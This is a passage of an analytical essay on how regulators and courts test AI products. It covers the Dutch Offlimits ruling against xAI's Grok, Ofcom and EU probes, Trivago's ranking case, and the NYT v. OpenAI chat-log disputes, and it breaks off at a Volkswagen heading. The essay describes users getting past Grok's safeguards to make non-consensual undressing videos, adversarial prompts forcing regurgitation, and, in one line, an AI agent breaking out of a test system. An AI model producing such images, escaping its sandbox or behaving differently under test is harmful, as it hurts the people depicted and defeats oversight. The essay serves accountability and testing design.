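Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online sexual abuse, wrote to the companies on 4 February demanding that they stop Grok from producing such images. It received no answer at first and went to court. In a letter dated 6 March, the companies' lawyers wrote that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok permits intimate images of real people without their consent, or sexual abuse images of children.

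The two sides met on 9 March. Offlimits said its tests still succeeded but gave no details. The lawyers wrote the same day to ask which account and tool Offlimits had used, and to request the exact prompts, the dates and the results. An agency should have those details ready before it makes an accusation.

After the meeting, Offlimits tested Grok again, giving it a photograph of a real man and obtaining a video showing him undressing. It sent this and other examples to the companies on 11 March, the day before the hearing, and wrote that both free and paid accounts could still produce illegal material.

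According to the court's own chronology, Offlimits made the video three days after the categorical denial in the letter of 6 March, although the judge stressed that both happened on the same day. The difference hardly matters, because the lawyers were describing safeguards that had supposedly been in place since January.

The court does not say who the man was or whether he had agreed to the test. Offlimits said that Grok had made the video without checking for consent, and the companies did not dispute this. The judge therefore concluded, provisionally, that the video infringed the man's privacy and data-protection rights. That conclusion is harder to understand if he had volunteered, but the missing check would still matter because Grok would presumably have handled a stranger's photograph the same way.

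A tester can partly close this gap by telling the chatbot that the person has not consented. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) mentions tests, reported by Reuters, in which Grok still produced sexualised images after users told it this. The article doesn't say when the tests took place, so it is unclear which safeguards they tested.

### Why doubt was enough

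Offlimits had brought summary proceedings, a fast Dutch procedure for urgent cases. The judge hears the parties once, usually without witnesses or experts, and gives a provisional ruling that does not bind a court in a later full trial. The claimant has to make its case plausible, or "aannemelijk" in the official Dutch text, Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Vonnis in kort geding van 26 maart 2026* (2026).

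Tech Policy Press' *Dutch court orders X Grok to stop AI-generated sexual abuse content* describes the case as depending on whether reasonable doubt remained. Such doubt helps the defendant in a criminal trial, but here it counted against the companies, largely because of what they had chosen to argue. They agreed with Offlimits that Grok should not produce these images, and said their measures made it impossible. The dispute was therefore about whether the measures worked, and the companies knew far more about that than Offlimits did. The judge held that the companies had not shown concretely that the measures were effective, while Offlimits had shown good reason to doubt it.

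The companies also argued that nobody can technically guarantee 100 per cent compliance. This argument has some merit, because an image generator's output varies from run to run and people who want a forbidden picture will keep rewording their requests. But the judge pointed out that it contradicts the claim that such images were impossible to make.

A defence claiming only that the filters stopped nearly every attempt might have been harder to rebut, because one video would not have contradicted it. The judge would then have had to decide how many failures the law allows.

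Offlimits' evidence about children was weaker. Offlimits submitted pictures, also made on 9 March, of a fictional girl it said was about 14. One was clearly sexualised but not explicit, and the judge could not establish that the figure was a minor. The judge did not decide whether the picture was illegal, and held only that users could push the limits and that some doubt about the safeguards remained.

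### The companies' own demonstration

The companies told the court that they had repeated Offlimits' prompts and that Grok had refused them. The judge found that this did not remove the doubt, but gave little explanation.

One weakness is that the companies reported refusals only from Grok-in-X, their name for the chatbot inside the social network. The judge says only that Offlimits' video was made "on Grok", so the companies may have tested a different way of using Grok from the one that produced the video. Another weakness is that the companies had received the examples by 11 March, and the ruling doesn't exclude the possibility that someone blocked those particular requests before the rerun.

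The ruling also does not state how many times they tried, and a filter that sometimes fails could still refuse a handful of requests. A company that wants to show its fix works should run many differently worded requests through every route, with an outsider watching, and hand over all the results.

The companies had not tried any prompts that specified a child's age, because the law forbids it. The judge accepted this but did not think it supported their case, since people who have not tested something can hardly be certain that it is impossible. In effect, if nobody can lawfully test a company's claim, the remaining doubt counts against the company.

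### What the court ordered

The judge prohibited xAI from generating or distributing sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands, unless those people have expressly consented. A second prohibition covers producing, distributing or possessing, in the Netherlands, images that count as child pornography under Dutch law. xAI also had to explain to Offlimits in writing how it had complied. X may not offer Grok as part of its network while Grok breaks these prohibitions. For X's American company, this restriction applies only to breaches of the first prohibition.

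The companies had objected that users make the images and that Grok is only their tool. The judge answered that xAI controls what Grok can do, so it is the right party to prevent the images, whether or not it is also liable for them.

The orders penalize each of the three companies €100,000 per day of non-compliance, up to €10 million each, so the total could reach €30 million. *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026) instead describes a single penalty with a single cap. The judge remarked that the companies would pay nothing if they had made these images impossible to generate, as they said.

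The order does not specify an acceptable failure rate, so one new video could be enough to start a dispute about penalties. Offlimits would receive any penalties, so it has a reason to keep testing and the companies have a reason to question its tests.

Offlimits (2026) reads the ruling as a worldwide ban, because Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives. The ruling has that effect in practice, but the judge did not order it. xAI could comply by protecting only Dutch residents if it found a reliable way to recognise them, but it is hard to see how it would do that.

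The order took effect immediately. No appeal is publicly known, and neither is any payment of a penalty.

### Several products under one name

People could use Grok through its account on X, a Grok page inside X, its own website, or a phone app. The companies had introduced safeguards separately for each route, which probably explains much of the disagreement about whether the fix worked. In court, they said the January measures covered Grok-in-X and the website. The judge could not see why the measures apparently did not apply to the phone app.

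The routes are also connected. A button under images on X sends the user to Grok's app or website to edit them, and another button there posts the result back on X. If the Grok account refuses a request, the user can therefore try the same picture in the app or on the website and still publish the result on X. The judge relied on this integration when extending the order to the network.

It was also unclear whether users had to pay. The companies said that only X Premium subscribers could still generate images through the Grok account, so that nobody could do it anonymously. Offlimits reported in March that a free account still worked. Both statements can be true if Offlimits did not go through the Grok account. Either way, a paywall reduces the number of users and makes them easier to trace, but it does not change what images the software will generate for subscribers.

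A retest therefore has to cover each route with both a free and a paid account, and request both still images and videos. Four routes, two kinds of account and two kinds of output make 16 combinations, and 20 runs of each make 320 runs in total. Some combinations may not exist, and the tester should record that too. The tester should vary the wording, since a company can easily block one sentence, and start some runs from an image already on X instead of an uploaded one. The companies said their safeguards applied globally, which a tester can check only by repeating part of the script from other countries.

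Each set of runs also needs a control, such as a request to change the background of the same photograph. If Grok refuses that too, the image editor may be switched off for that account, so the refusals are weak evidence that the safeguard works. The tester should repeat the whole script some weeks later, because the company may loosen a filter without announcing it.

### How many images?

None of these tests shows how many sexualised images Grok produced. The best-known figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group behind the ChatGPT tests that Florida cites. The Amsterdam court quotes the group's estimate that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including 23,338 that appeared to depict children.

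The group estimated the 3 million figure from a random sample of 20,000 of the approximately 4.6 million images Grok had posted on X. About 65 per cent of the sample was sexualised. With a sample that large, chance could move the estimate by only about 1 per cent.

The figure for children is a rough estimate. It amounts to about one image in 200, so the sample must have contained only about 100 such images. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

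Mistakes in sorting the images could affect the count more than chance does. Researchers normally sort this many images with a classifier, a program that assigns each one to a category. If the classifier wrongly put one ordinary image in 200 into the category of sexualised children, it would double the count. A person has to check the images in that category, and even a careful person cannot always tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, especially when the person shown is invented.

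AI Forensics, a non-profit based in Paris, looked at a similar number of images that the Grok account posted between 25 December and 1 January. Just over half showed people in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis, and about 2 per cent showed people who looked 18 or younger. That 2 per cent is not comparable with the Center's figure, which is a quarter as large, because AI Forensics counted apparent age and the Center counted sexualised images of children. AI Forensics' sample also began before Musk announced the editing feature, so it mixes images from before and after the launch.

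The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* gives a third figure, at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, which it attributes to the *New York Times* and the Center. That is 200,000 a day, compared with about 270,000 a day for the 11-day estimate. The two do not conflict, because the lower number is a minimum and covers only women.

"Sexualised" is also a much broader category than "illegal". A picture of an invented adult in a bikini counts as sexualised, and so does one that a model made of herself. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) calls the 23,000 images child sexual abuse material, but the Center wrote only that they "appear to depict children". On the other hand, both groups examined images posted on X, so they missed any that people made in the app and didn't share.

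The Center's estimate shows how large the problem was, but not whether the safeguards reduced it, mainly because the period it covers ended on 8 January, the day before the paywall and six days before X's announcement.

An agency could test whether the fix worked by drawing the same kind of sample from the weeks after 20 January and sorting it with the same classifier. If the classifier overcounts, it would probably do so in both periods, so the comparison would still be useful. The agency would also need the number of requests from X's logs, because a fall in images could mean that the filters worked or that people had lost interest.

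### When the test itself would be a crime

A test that gets a chatbot to produce sexual images of children creates illegal material, whereas an investigator who asks for a false medical licence breaks no law by receiving one. Ofcom (2026), the British online safety regulator, explains that possessing intimate images of anyone under 18 is a crime in the UK, whether the images are real or artificial. Since 6 February 2026 it has also been unlawful there to create or request an intimate image of anyone without their consent. A British tester should therefore use only photographs of adults who have agreed in writing.

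Tests with adults provide a little evidence about the safeguards for children, because the same software handles both. But xAI described separate filters for requests about minors, and these could be much better or worse than the ones for adults.

Some indirect tests are lawful. An agency could, with permission, give the company's age-recognition software ordinary photographs of clothed children and adults and count how often it classifies a child as an adult. It could also demand the logs of blocked requests and the company's own test results. Specialist bodies can examine material already in circulation. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom launches formal investigation X Grok sexualised imagery* reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, had found criminal imagery of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok. Someone would still have to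 trace the images to Grok, for example through X's records.

In November 2025 the British government proposed a more direct solution, a change in the law that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Foundation, to test whether models can produce abuse images. Authorised testers could then check a claim like xAI's without committing an offence. The proposal covered only authorised testers, so a journalist or a foreign agency could not simply rely on it.

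### Ofcom and the European Commission

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. When X announced its safeguards, Ofcom called them "a welcome development" but kept the case open.

Ofcom then tested the product itself. Its *Transparency notice* (2023), which it keeps updating, states that its researchers would examine X, and Grok on X, in February and March 2026 using accounts and devices that Ofcom managed. Digital Policy Alert lists this as a "behavioural audit", announced on 17 February. Ofcom has not published the results. By announcing the audit in advance, Ofcom was open about its testing but also told X roughly when to expect it. For other research, which began in the summer, Ofcom planned, where necessary, to use accounts that nobody could trace to it.

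The audit covered Grok only on X because of a gap in British law. The Online Safety Act applies to services where users share content with each other, search services and pornography. A chatbot that makes a picture for one person, without searching the internet, mostly falls outside it. Ofcom therefore said in February that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. The Amsterdam judge's main doubt was whether the safeguards covered the phone app, and Ofcom's audit would not have resolved it.

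By October Ofcom had found one fault, though not the one that started the case. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), users who had not proved their age could still see pornography on X in certain circumstances. X changed its system immediately. Ofcom then narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content, and has not yet issued a provisional finding that X broke the law. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

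Ofcom is also testing Grok as part of a wider study of chatbots that includes ChatGPT. Its *Transparency notice* (2026) describes user accounts for fictional teenagers and adults, and a structured protocol for recording how the chatbots respond. Ofcom expects to finish the study by the end of the year and publish soon afterwards.

The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the case concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its network. The Commission said when it opened the case that those risks "appear to have materialised", but it had reached no decision by early December. The Commission is not known to have tested Grok itself, although EU law gives it considerable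 powers to inspect such systems.

The Commission may not need a test for much of this case. Very large platforms must assess their own risks every year, and Vergnolle found that none of X's three published reports mentioned Grok as a risk. In one of them, X rated the spread of child abuse material on its platform as a "low risk item". X could reply that Grok is a separate service, which Vergnolle disputes. To settle that, the Commission would need contracts and technical records showing how closely X and Grok are connected, and another video would add little.

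## Trivago and ChatGPT: getting and reading the company's own records

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) relied heavily on Trivago's own data in its case against the hotel price comparison website. At trial, experts from both sides testified about how Trivago's software ranked the offers its customers saw.

The *New York Times* and other publishers have fought OpenAI to obtain 20 million ChatGPT conversations in a private copyright suit. An agency that demands chat logs is likely to face many of the same problems.

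### How Trivago chose the green price

Trivago's television adverts promised Australians their "ideal hotel for the best price". A customer who searched for a city saw a list of hotels, each with prices from several booking sites. One price stood out in large green type above a "View Deal" button. The booking sites paid Trivago a fee, set by their bids, for each click on their offers. The ACCC sued in August 2018, alleging that Trivago presented the green price as the cheapest or otherwise the best, but chose it mainly for the fee.

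A mystery shopper could have found hotels where a cheaper price appeared in small type beside the green one. But customers never saw the fees, and Trivago did not display an offer if the fee was below a minimum. Only the company's records could show how many cheaper offers it had left out.

The ACCC first used its legal power to demand information. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020) quotes some of Trivago's answers. Over 13 months, consumers clicked on a green price in about 20 million sessions and opened the list of further deals in only 4.7 million. The judge accepted that this supported the ACCC's argument that the green price was prominent. The ACCC had asked how many consumers did each of these things, but Trivago did not record that, so it counted sessions instead. A session ended after an hour without activity. An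 agency that does not know what a company records may get the closest available figure rather than the one it asked for.

Trivago supplied data on its ranking for four cities on three dates between December 2017 and April 2018. Victor Bajanov, a data analyst, examined the data for the ACCC, and David Parkes, a Harvard computer scientist, examined it for Trivago. They agreed that in 66.8 per cent of listings the top offer was more expensive than another offer for the same hotel, including offers Trivago had not displayed.

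Many of the differences were small. The green price was the cheapest in 33.2 per cent of listings, and less than about 1 per cent more expensive (A$2 on a A$200 room) in another 30 per cent. In about 11 per cent of listings it was more than 10 per cent more expensive. The 66.8 per cent figure therefore measures how often the green price was not the cheapest, not how much customers lost.

### What the experts disputed

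The experts disagreed about how much the fee mattered. Bajanov trained a program on the actual results to predict which offer would rank first, and measured how much each piece of information helped. The fee accounted for 53 to 59 per cent of the prediction and the price of the room for no more than 1 per cent. Parkes took Trivago's formula, varied the fees and prices, and observed how the top offer changed. By his method, the price accounted for 46 to 60 per cent and the fee for 34 to 45 per cent.

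Both results can be correct. Suppose four sites offer a room at A$200 or A$201, and a fifth charges A$300. The fifth has almost no chance of the top place, so price matters a great deal, but the fee decides among the other four. If most real offers are close in price, a program that learns from them will find that the fee almost entirely explains which offer gets the top place.

The judge did not choose between the methods, because they measured different things. Even on Parkes's figures, the fee was the second most important factor. The experts also agreed that when a more expensive offer ranked above the cheapest one, a difference in fees was the best explanation.

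Trivago argued that a more expensive offer might be better in other ways. Parkes searched the website himself on three days in 2019 and found 85 listings where the top offer cost at least 1 per cent more than the cheapest one displayed. He checked both offers for extras such as free cancellation and breakfast. Where he found a statistically significant difference, it favoured the top offer. He inferred that booking sites bid more for better offers, which would make the fee a sign of quality.

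The judge rejected that inference. Neither expert knew how booking sites decided their bids, and Parkes had not estimated what the extras were worth. His searches also missed the offers that Trivago did not display, as any outsider's searches would.

Trivago could have called an employee to explain its system, but did not. One input to the ranking depended on a score that Trivago said measured the quality of a booking site's web page. Neither expert could examine how Trivago calculated the score, and the judge refused to accept the description without verification.

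Trivago argued on appeal that Bajanov's analysis was irrelevant because it examined the ranking's results and not the code. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020), three judges called this "a distraction". They said Trivago had offered no cogent reason why a court could not infer how an algorithm works from its outcomes. That reasoning is useful to agencies that test AI products, but Bajanov had the prices and fees behind each outcome, and a person who questions a chatbot has no comparable data.

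The ACCC won without proving everything it had alleged. It had said that Trivago chose the top offer "primarily" for the fee, but the judge found only that the fee was "a very significant factor". That was enough because what Trivago had told customers about the green price was often untrue.

### From listings to losses

In 2022 the court fined Trivago A$44.7 million. The ACCC had asked for at least A$90 million and Trivago had proposed no more than A$15 million. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022) sets out figures that the two sides had agreed on for the whole period from December 2016 to September 2019. Customers clicked about 57 million times on a green price that was not the cheapest, which was about 54 per cent of all clicks on green prices. This is lower than the earlier figure of 66.8 per cent partly because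 it counts only clicks, while the earlier figure includes listings that nobody clicked on.

Trivago's records did not show what most customers did after they clicked on an offer. Some booking sites reported bookings back to Trivago, and about 3 per cent of clicks to those sites led to a booking. The parties used such data to estimate that customers had paid about A$37 million more than the cheapest offers would have cost, or about A$30 million more after refunds for cancelled stays.

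Official summaries of data like this need checking against the judgment. The ACCC says in *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers* that Trivago received about A$58 million in fees from clicks on offers that were not the cheapest. The judgment puts those fees at about A$92 million. The A$58 million is the higher of two estimates of how much more Trivago earned than it would have if the same customers had clicked on the cheapest offers.

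### The Times and the "deceptive prompts"

The *Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles and attached examples of ChatGPT reproducing them. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had used "deceptive prompts" to get these examples, according to The Verge's *OpenAI claims the Times cheated to get ChatGPT to regurgitate articles*. OpenAI had described this kind of copying, which engineers call regurgitation, as "a rare bug".

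This objection, like the one to the Pennsylvania investigator's questions, matters mainly when the charge is about how often something happens. If a tester needed a thousand attempts and kept the best one, that example shows very little about what ordinary users receive.

More than two years later, OpenAI was still asking for the prompts behind the examples and also wanted to question the consultant who had worked on them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). An agency should assume that its own testers will face the same requests, and should keep their failed attempts as well as the successful ones.

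Neither side could settle what ordinary users receive by writing more prompts. For that they needed a sample of real conversations.

### How the court got to 20 million conversations

The publishers first had to get the evidence preserved. In 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all its ChatGPT logs, including "temporary" chats and chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke long-standing privacy norms. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein denied the objection, pointing out that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to retain data for legal proceedings.

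The sample size was a compromise. The *Times* wanted 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million and said it would need about 12 weeks to anonymise them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025). This is called de-identification in the court papers, and it means removing or masking names and other details that could identify the user.

OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample, proposing instead to search the 20 million conversations itself and produce only those that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected this and ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample on 7 November 2025. In a letter a week later, OpenAI (2025) told the court that de-identifying so many records was technically complicated and would take until the end of the month.

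OpenAI objected mainly on behalf of people who had nothing to do with the case. Its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) argued that, as the publishers conceded, more than 99.99 per cent of the conversations were unrelated to their claims about ChatGPT's answers. This is a serious privacy argument, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. It is weaker as an argument that those conversations are irrelevant, because calculating the rate of harmful conversations requires knowing how many were harmless.

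OpenAI's proposal would have supplied that total, but OpenAI would have designed the search. A search for identical sentences, for example, misses an article that the chatbot has lightly reworded. With the full sample, the publishers could run their own searches.

On 2 December Wang refused to reconsider. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she found OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk, given the de-identification and a court order restricting use of the data. Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. In a statement quoted in Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, OpenAI said the publishers may search the conversations but may not copy or print any that are not directly relevant.

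### The dispute over what was missing

The publishers now say that the sample is unreliable. In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026), as they call themselves, asked the court to punish OpenAI for how it had handled the logs. They allege that it:

- deleted billions of conversations, or compressed them so that nobody could search them;
- replaced millions of the logs they had selected with others;
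- removed so much text in de-identification that the logs became "unusable";
- told the court it had no means of searching its logs, when it had already done so.

These are one side's allegations, and much of the evidence is blacked out in the public version. The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the full logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying.

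Missing logs can bias a sample unless they disappeared at random. For example, a user who had just used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be more likely than others to delete the chat, in which case a sample of the surviving chats would understate the copying. An agency could look for signs of this by asking for the number of conversations created and deleted each month and comparing the sample with those totals. Correcting for the bias would be harder, because the text of the deleted chats is gone.

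The motion also gives an idea of the work involved. The publishers count at least 14 earlier motions, 11 hearings and six court-ordered settlement conferences. They first asked for material on ChatGPT's copying in February 2024, nearly two years before Stein's ruling.

### What the logs have shown

OpenAI relied on the sample anyway when it asked the court in September to decide the case without a trial. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that its expert found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 833,000. The longest passages anyone identified were 29 and 43 words.

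By OpenAI's account, the publishers' experts found similar or lower rates. The expert for the *Times* and the Daily News papers found a rate of 0.00011 per cent, or 22 conversations in 20 million. OpenAI also gives a rate of 0.000002 per cent for another publisher, The Intercept. That is less than half a conversation in 20 million, so either that expert used a different total or the figure is wrong.

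Microsoft, which the publishers are also suing, handed over 8.2 million conversations with its chatbot Copilot. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*, gives the results from the company's court filings. They look very different from OpenAI's:

| Logs searched | What counted as a match | Matches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million ChatGPT conversations | Verbatim copying of the publishers' works | 24 | 0.00012% |
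| 8.2 million Copilot conversations | At least 16 words in common with news content | 59,545 | 0.73% |
| 8.2 million Copilot conversations | At least 30 words matching one of the authors' books | 24 | 0.0003% |

The share for news in Copilot is about 6,000 times the share in ChatGPT, but this does not mean that Copilot copies 6,000 times as much. The Copilot conversations were chosen because they mentioned the publishers' websites, so they were more likely to contain news. In addition, the Copilot count concerns articles the chatbot used as sources for its answers, whereas OpenAI's argument is mostly about text a model retains from training. Sixteen words may also be only a headline and part of a sentence.

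The choice of denominator matters just as much. If over 99.99 per cent of the ChatGPT conversations were irrelevant, fewer than 2,000 could have been relevant. Assuming the 24 matches were among those, at least 1.2 per cent of the relevant conversations contained copying. The same matches let OpenAI truthfully say that copying almost never happens in ChatGPT and let the publishers say that it happens in more than one in a hundred relevant conversations. Before seeing the data, an agency has to decide which rate its charge is about.

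A tiny rate can also add up to many cases. If people had a billion conversations a day with a chatbot, a rate of one in 833,000 would mean about 1,200 cases a day.

OpenAI's expert also ran scripted tests. Prompts about 710 randomly chosen works produced over 68,000 answers, none of which regurgitated text. More than 9,400 "adversarial" prompts, designed to force copying from 19 works, recovered 2.3 per cent of the text on average. Some of the publishers' experts used over 250 million prompts, non-public models and API settings that ChatGPT's customers do not have. OpenAI says they extracted parts of fewer than 2.6 per cent of the works.

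OpenAI presents that percentage as small, but the *Times* alone is suing over about 6 million articles, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, and 2.6 per cent of those is 156,000. The forced tests are evidence of what the models retain, which may matter in a copyright case, but they are poor evidence of what customers see.

No court has yet decided what this evidence proves. The publishers and OpenAI were still waiting for a ruling on 2 November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

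### What logs can settle

Logs are the best evidence of how often something happens to real users. A script of 68,000 prompts could not have measured a rate of one in 833,000, and any rate it found would have depended on the prompts chosen. A random sample of logs also avoids the main weakness of the shared chats that Florida cites against OpenAI, which is that they include only conversations users chose to make public.

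To use logs as evidence about earlier versions, the agency should ask for the date and model version of each conversation, because it may not be able to tell from the text alone which model wrote a response.

Even a very large random sample will contain few examples of a rare but serious harm. If a chatbot encouraged suicide in one conversation in 10 million, a sample of 20 million would contain two such conversations on average, and about one sample in seven would contain none. An agency could also ask for a second set of logs, such as every conversation that the company's own filters flagged for self-harm. It should keep the two sets separate, because it can estimate the overall rate only from the random sample.

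Scoring conversations is harder for an agency than for a newspaper. A program can compare a chatbot's answer with an article word for word, but a person has to judge whether medical advice was dangerous. Nobody can read 20 million conversations, so a classifier would have to select which ones people review. If it wrongly selected one harmless conversation in a thousand, people would have to check about 20,000 false alarms.

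### What logs leave out

When a safety filter replaces a harmful answer with a refusal before the user sees it, the log may contain the original answer, the refusal, or both. An investigator who reads only the original answer would report a harm that never reached the user. If the log contains only the refusal, the investigator cannot tell whether it came from the model or the filter, which matters if the company later switches the filter off.

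Removing personal details from the records can also remove evidence. A case about children depends on users' ages, and one under a state's law may depend on where they live. If the company strips out account numbers, nobody can tell that thirty conversations over two months came from one person, and some of the worst alleged harms developed that slowly. The company could instead replace each account number with a random code and each age with a range. That would protect users less than full removal, because a long series of conversations can identify someone without a name.

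A log also doesn't show what happened after the chat. Trivago usually could not tell whether a click led to a booking, and OpenAI usually cannot tell whether a user took the dose that ChatGPT suggested. An agency would need complaints, medical records or interviews to prove injury, though it can prove deception without them.

### What American agencies have demanded

The FTC's September 2025 orders on companion chatbots come closest to a demand for logs. The FTC sent them to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The orders mostly required documents and written answers, but also a sample of each product's outputs on listed subjects.

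That sample is much weaker evidence than the one the *Times* obtained, because each company selects its own. The agency could reduce the problem by asking how the company drew the sample and what share of all conversations concerned each subject. The FTC may not have been able to demand 20 million conversations through these orders, because they contain an exception for communications-privacy law.

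The states' investigation of OpenAI, which became public in June 2026, appears to focus on documents. New York's subpoena covers user data, which could include conversations, but news reports don't mention a demand for a sample of conversations.

The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026 also seem to focus on documents. The agency later sought testimony from Anthropic's executives, which may help where documents are unclear. Testimony might have helped in the Trivago case, where no employee explained how the company calculated its score for web pages.

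The full demands are not public, so they may include requests for logs. Logs of the security incidents that the demands cover would be easier to obtain than customers' chats. When an AI agent breaks out of a company's test system, the record of its actions probably contains few private conversations, so the company would have less reason to object on its users' behalf.

Documents are often enough to prove what a company claimed, what it knew and whether it had tested its product. An agency that also wants to prove how often the product does something should demand that the company preserve its logs before the agency has settled the size of the sample or how to protect users' privacy. The publishers say that OpenAI kept deleting relevant records for more than a year after they sued.

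## Barclay cigarettes, Volkswagen and Uber: products that behave differently under test

A company's logs show what its customers received, which can differ from what a tester receives even if the tester makes no mistakes. The FTC learned this in the early 1980s, when its laboratory measured 1 milligram of tar from a Barclay cigarette that gave smokers several times as much. The courts that ruled against the manufacturer did not find that it had meant to fool the laboratory. Volkswagen and Uber, by contrast, deliberately treated testers differently from everybody else.

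### The smoking machine and the Barclay

From 1967 the FTC measured the tar in American cigarettes with a smoking machine. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Federal Trade Commission v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (Bork, 1985), the machine took a two-second puff of 35 millilitres once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length, and the laboratory then weighed the tar. People don't smoke like that, and the FTC did not claim that they do. It published the ratings so that smokers could compare brands. Someone who smoked two cigarettes in the same way should get about twice as much tar from one rated 10 milligrams as from one rated 5.

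Brown & Williamson launched Barclay nationally in January 1981 and advertised it as having 1 milligram of tar, one of the lowest figures claimed on the market. Within six months it had more than 1 per cent of American cigarette sales. Competitors R.J. Reynolds and Philip Morris complained that smokers got much more tar from a Barclay than the testing machine measured.

The reason was the filter. Most low-tar cigarettes have small holes near the filter that let in outside air to mix with the smoke before it reaches the mouth. According to the trial judge in *FTC v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (Gesell, 1983), Barclay instead carried the air through four sealed channels that opened beside the smoker's lips. The lips apparently draped over the openings and kept some of the air out, but the test machine had no lips to block the openings.

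A modest loss of air can greatly increase the smoke in a puff. Suppose a puff is 80 per cent air and 20 per cent smoke. If the smoker gets a third less air but takes the same size of puff, the air falls to about 53 per cent and the smoke more than doubles, to about 47 per cent.

Both competitors submitted experiments. For Philip Morris, an independent laboratory had smokers puff on several brands, first with a tip that kept their lips off the filter and then without it. Removing the tip cut the flow of outside air by about a third for Barclay and made almost no difference for the other brands. In a similar test, Reynolds found a drop of almost half for Barclay and none for a brand called Now. The other brands served as a control, because a fault in the apparatus would probably have affected them too.

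Brown & Williamson replied that these were only laboratory experiments, but it had no airflow studies of its own. It relied instead on studies that measured a nicotine by-product in smokers' blood. In one of them, Barclay smokers took in 1.5 to 2 times as much nicotine as smokers of other 1-milligram brands. The company's expert argued that this was because Barclay had more nicotine per milligram of tar. Gesell gave this argument little weight, because the ratio was disputed and extra tar could also have explained the result.

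The FTC ran no experiments of its own on Barclay's filter. It collected studies from the industry and hired three outside experts, who estimated the true rating at 3 to 7 milligrams. Relying on a company's competitors is risky because they may hand over only the results that suit them. Gesell trusted the competitors' airflow data, partly because they had agreed to turn over the research they compiled for the Barclay investigation. He gave very little weight to their surveys of how consumers understood the adverts, because he had reason to believe they had released only selected parts. An agency that uses one AI company's tests of another's product should therefore ask for the results of every test run.

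Gesell found it enough that the airflow fell and that Barclay's unusual filter was apparently responsible. He did not decide for certain why it fell. His approach is encouraging for agencies that can show how a chatbot behaves but not what happens inside the model.

### What the appeals court held

After the FTC withdrew its rating, Brown & Williamson kept advertising 1 milligram of tar. It changed only the fine print, which now referred to "a recognized method used by B & W" and supported by independent laboratories. The FTC conceded that this was literally true.

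In 1985 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the claim was deceptive anyway. Smokers used the numbers to compare brands, Barclay gave them disproportionately more tar than other 1-milligram cigarettes, and a disclaimer would not correct the impression. The FTC did not need a consumer survey to prove this, and it did not have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone. The agency had lost one point at trial, where Gesell found it had not shown that the slogan "99% tar free" was deceptive on its own.

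The appeals court narrowed the order against Brown & Williamson. Gesell had barred the company from advertising any specific tar figure unless the FTC approved the figure or the method behind it. The appeals judges objected that this would make the FTC's machine test the only legitimate one, although the agency had never adopted it through a formal rule. They said the company must be free to advertise results from a new method, provided the company gave enough information about competing brands to avoid confusion.

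An AI company could have a similar problem when advertising a true benchmark score. If it ran the benchmark through the API, and customers reasonably took the score to describe the app, the FTC could argue that the advert was misleading. Wang and colleagues found gaps between the API and the app large enough to matter.

The smoking machine also had a more general flaw, because people who switch to low-tar cigarettes tend to smoke them more intensively. In an 800-person study that Brown & Williamson presented, some brands had nicotine ratings seven times as high as others, but the by-product in smokers' blood differed by only 30 to 40 per cent on average. Gesell still thought the ratings had some value. The FTC decided in 1987 to close its laboratory, and its figures for 1994 came from the manufacturers, according to its *Report of "Tar," Nicotine, and Carbon Monoxide*. In 2008 it voted 4-0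 to withdraw its guidance on the test, and said it would not give its "stamp of approval" to a confusing or misleading method.

### Volkswagen on the road

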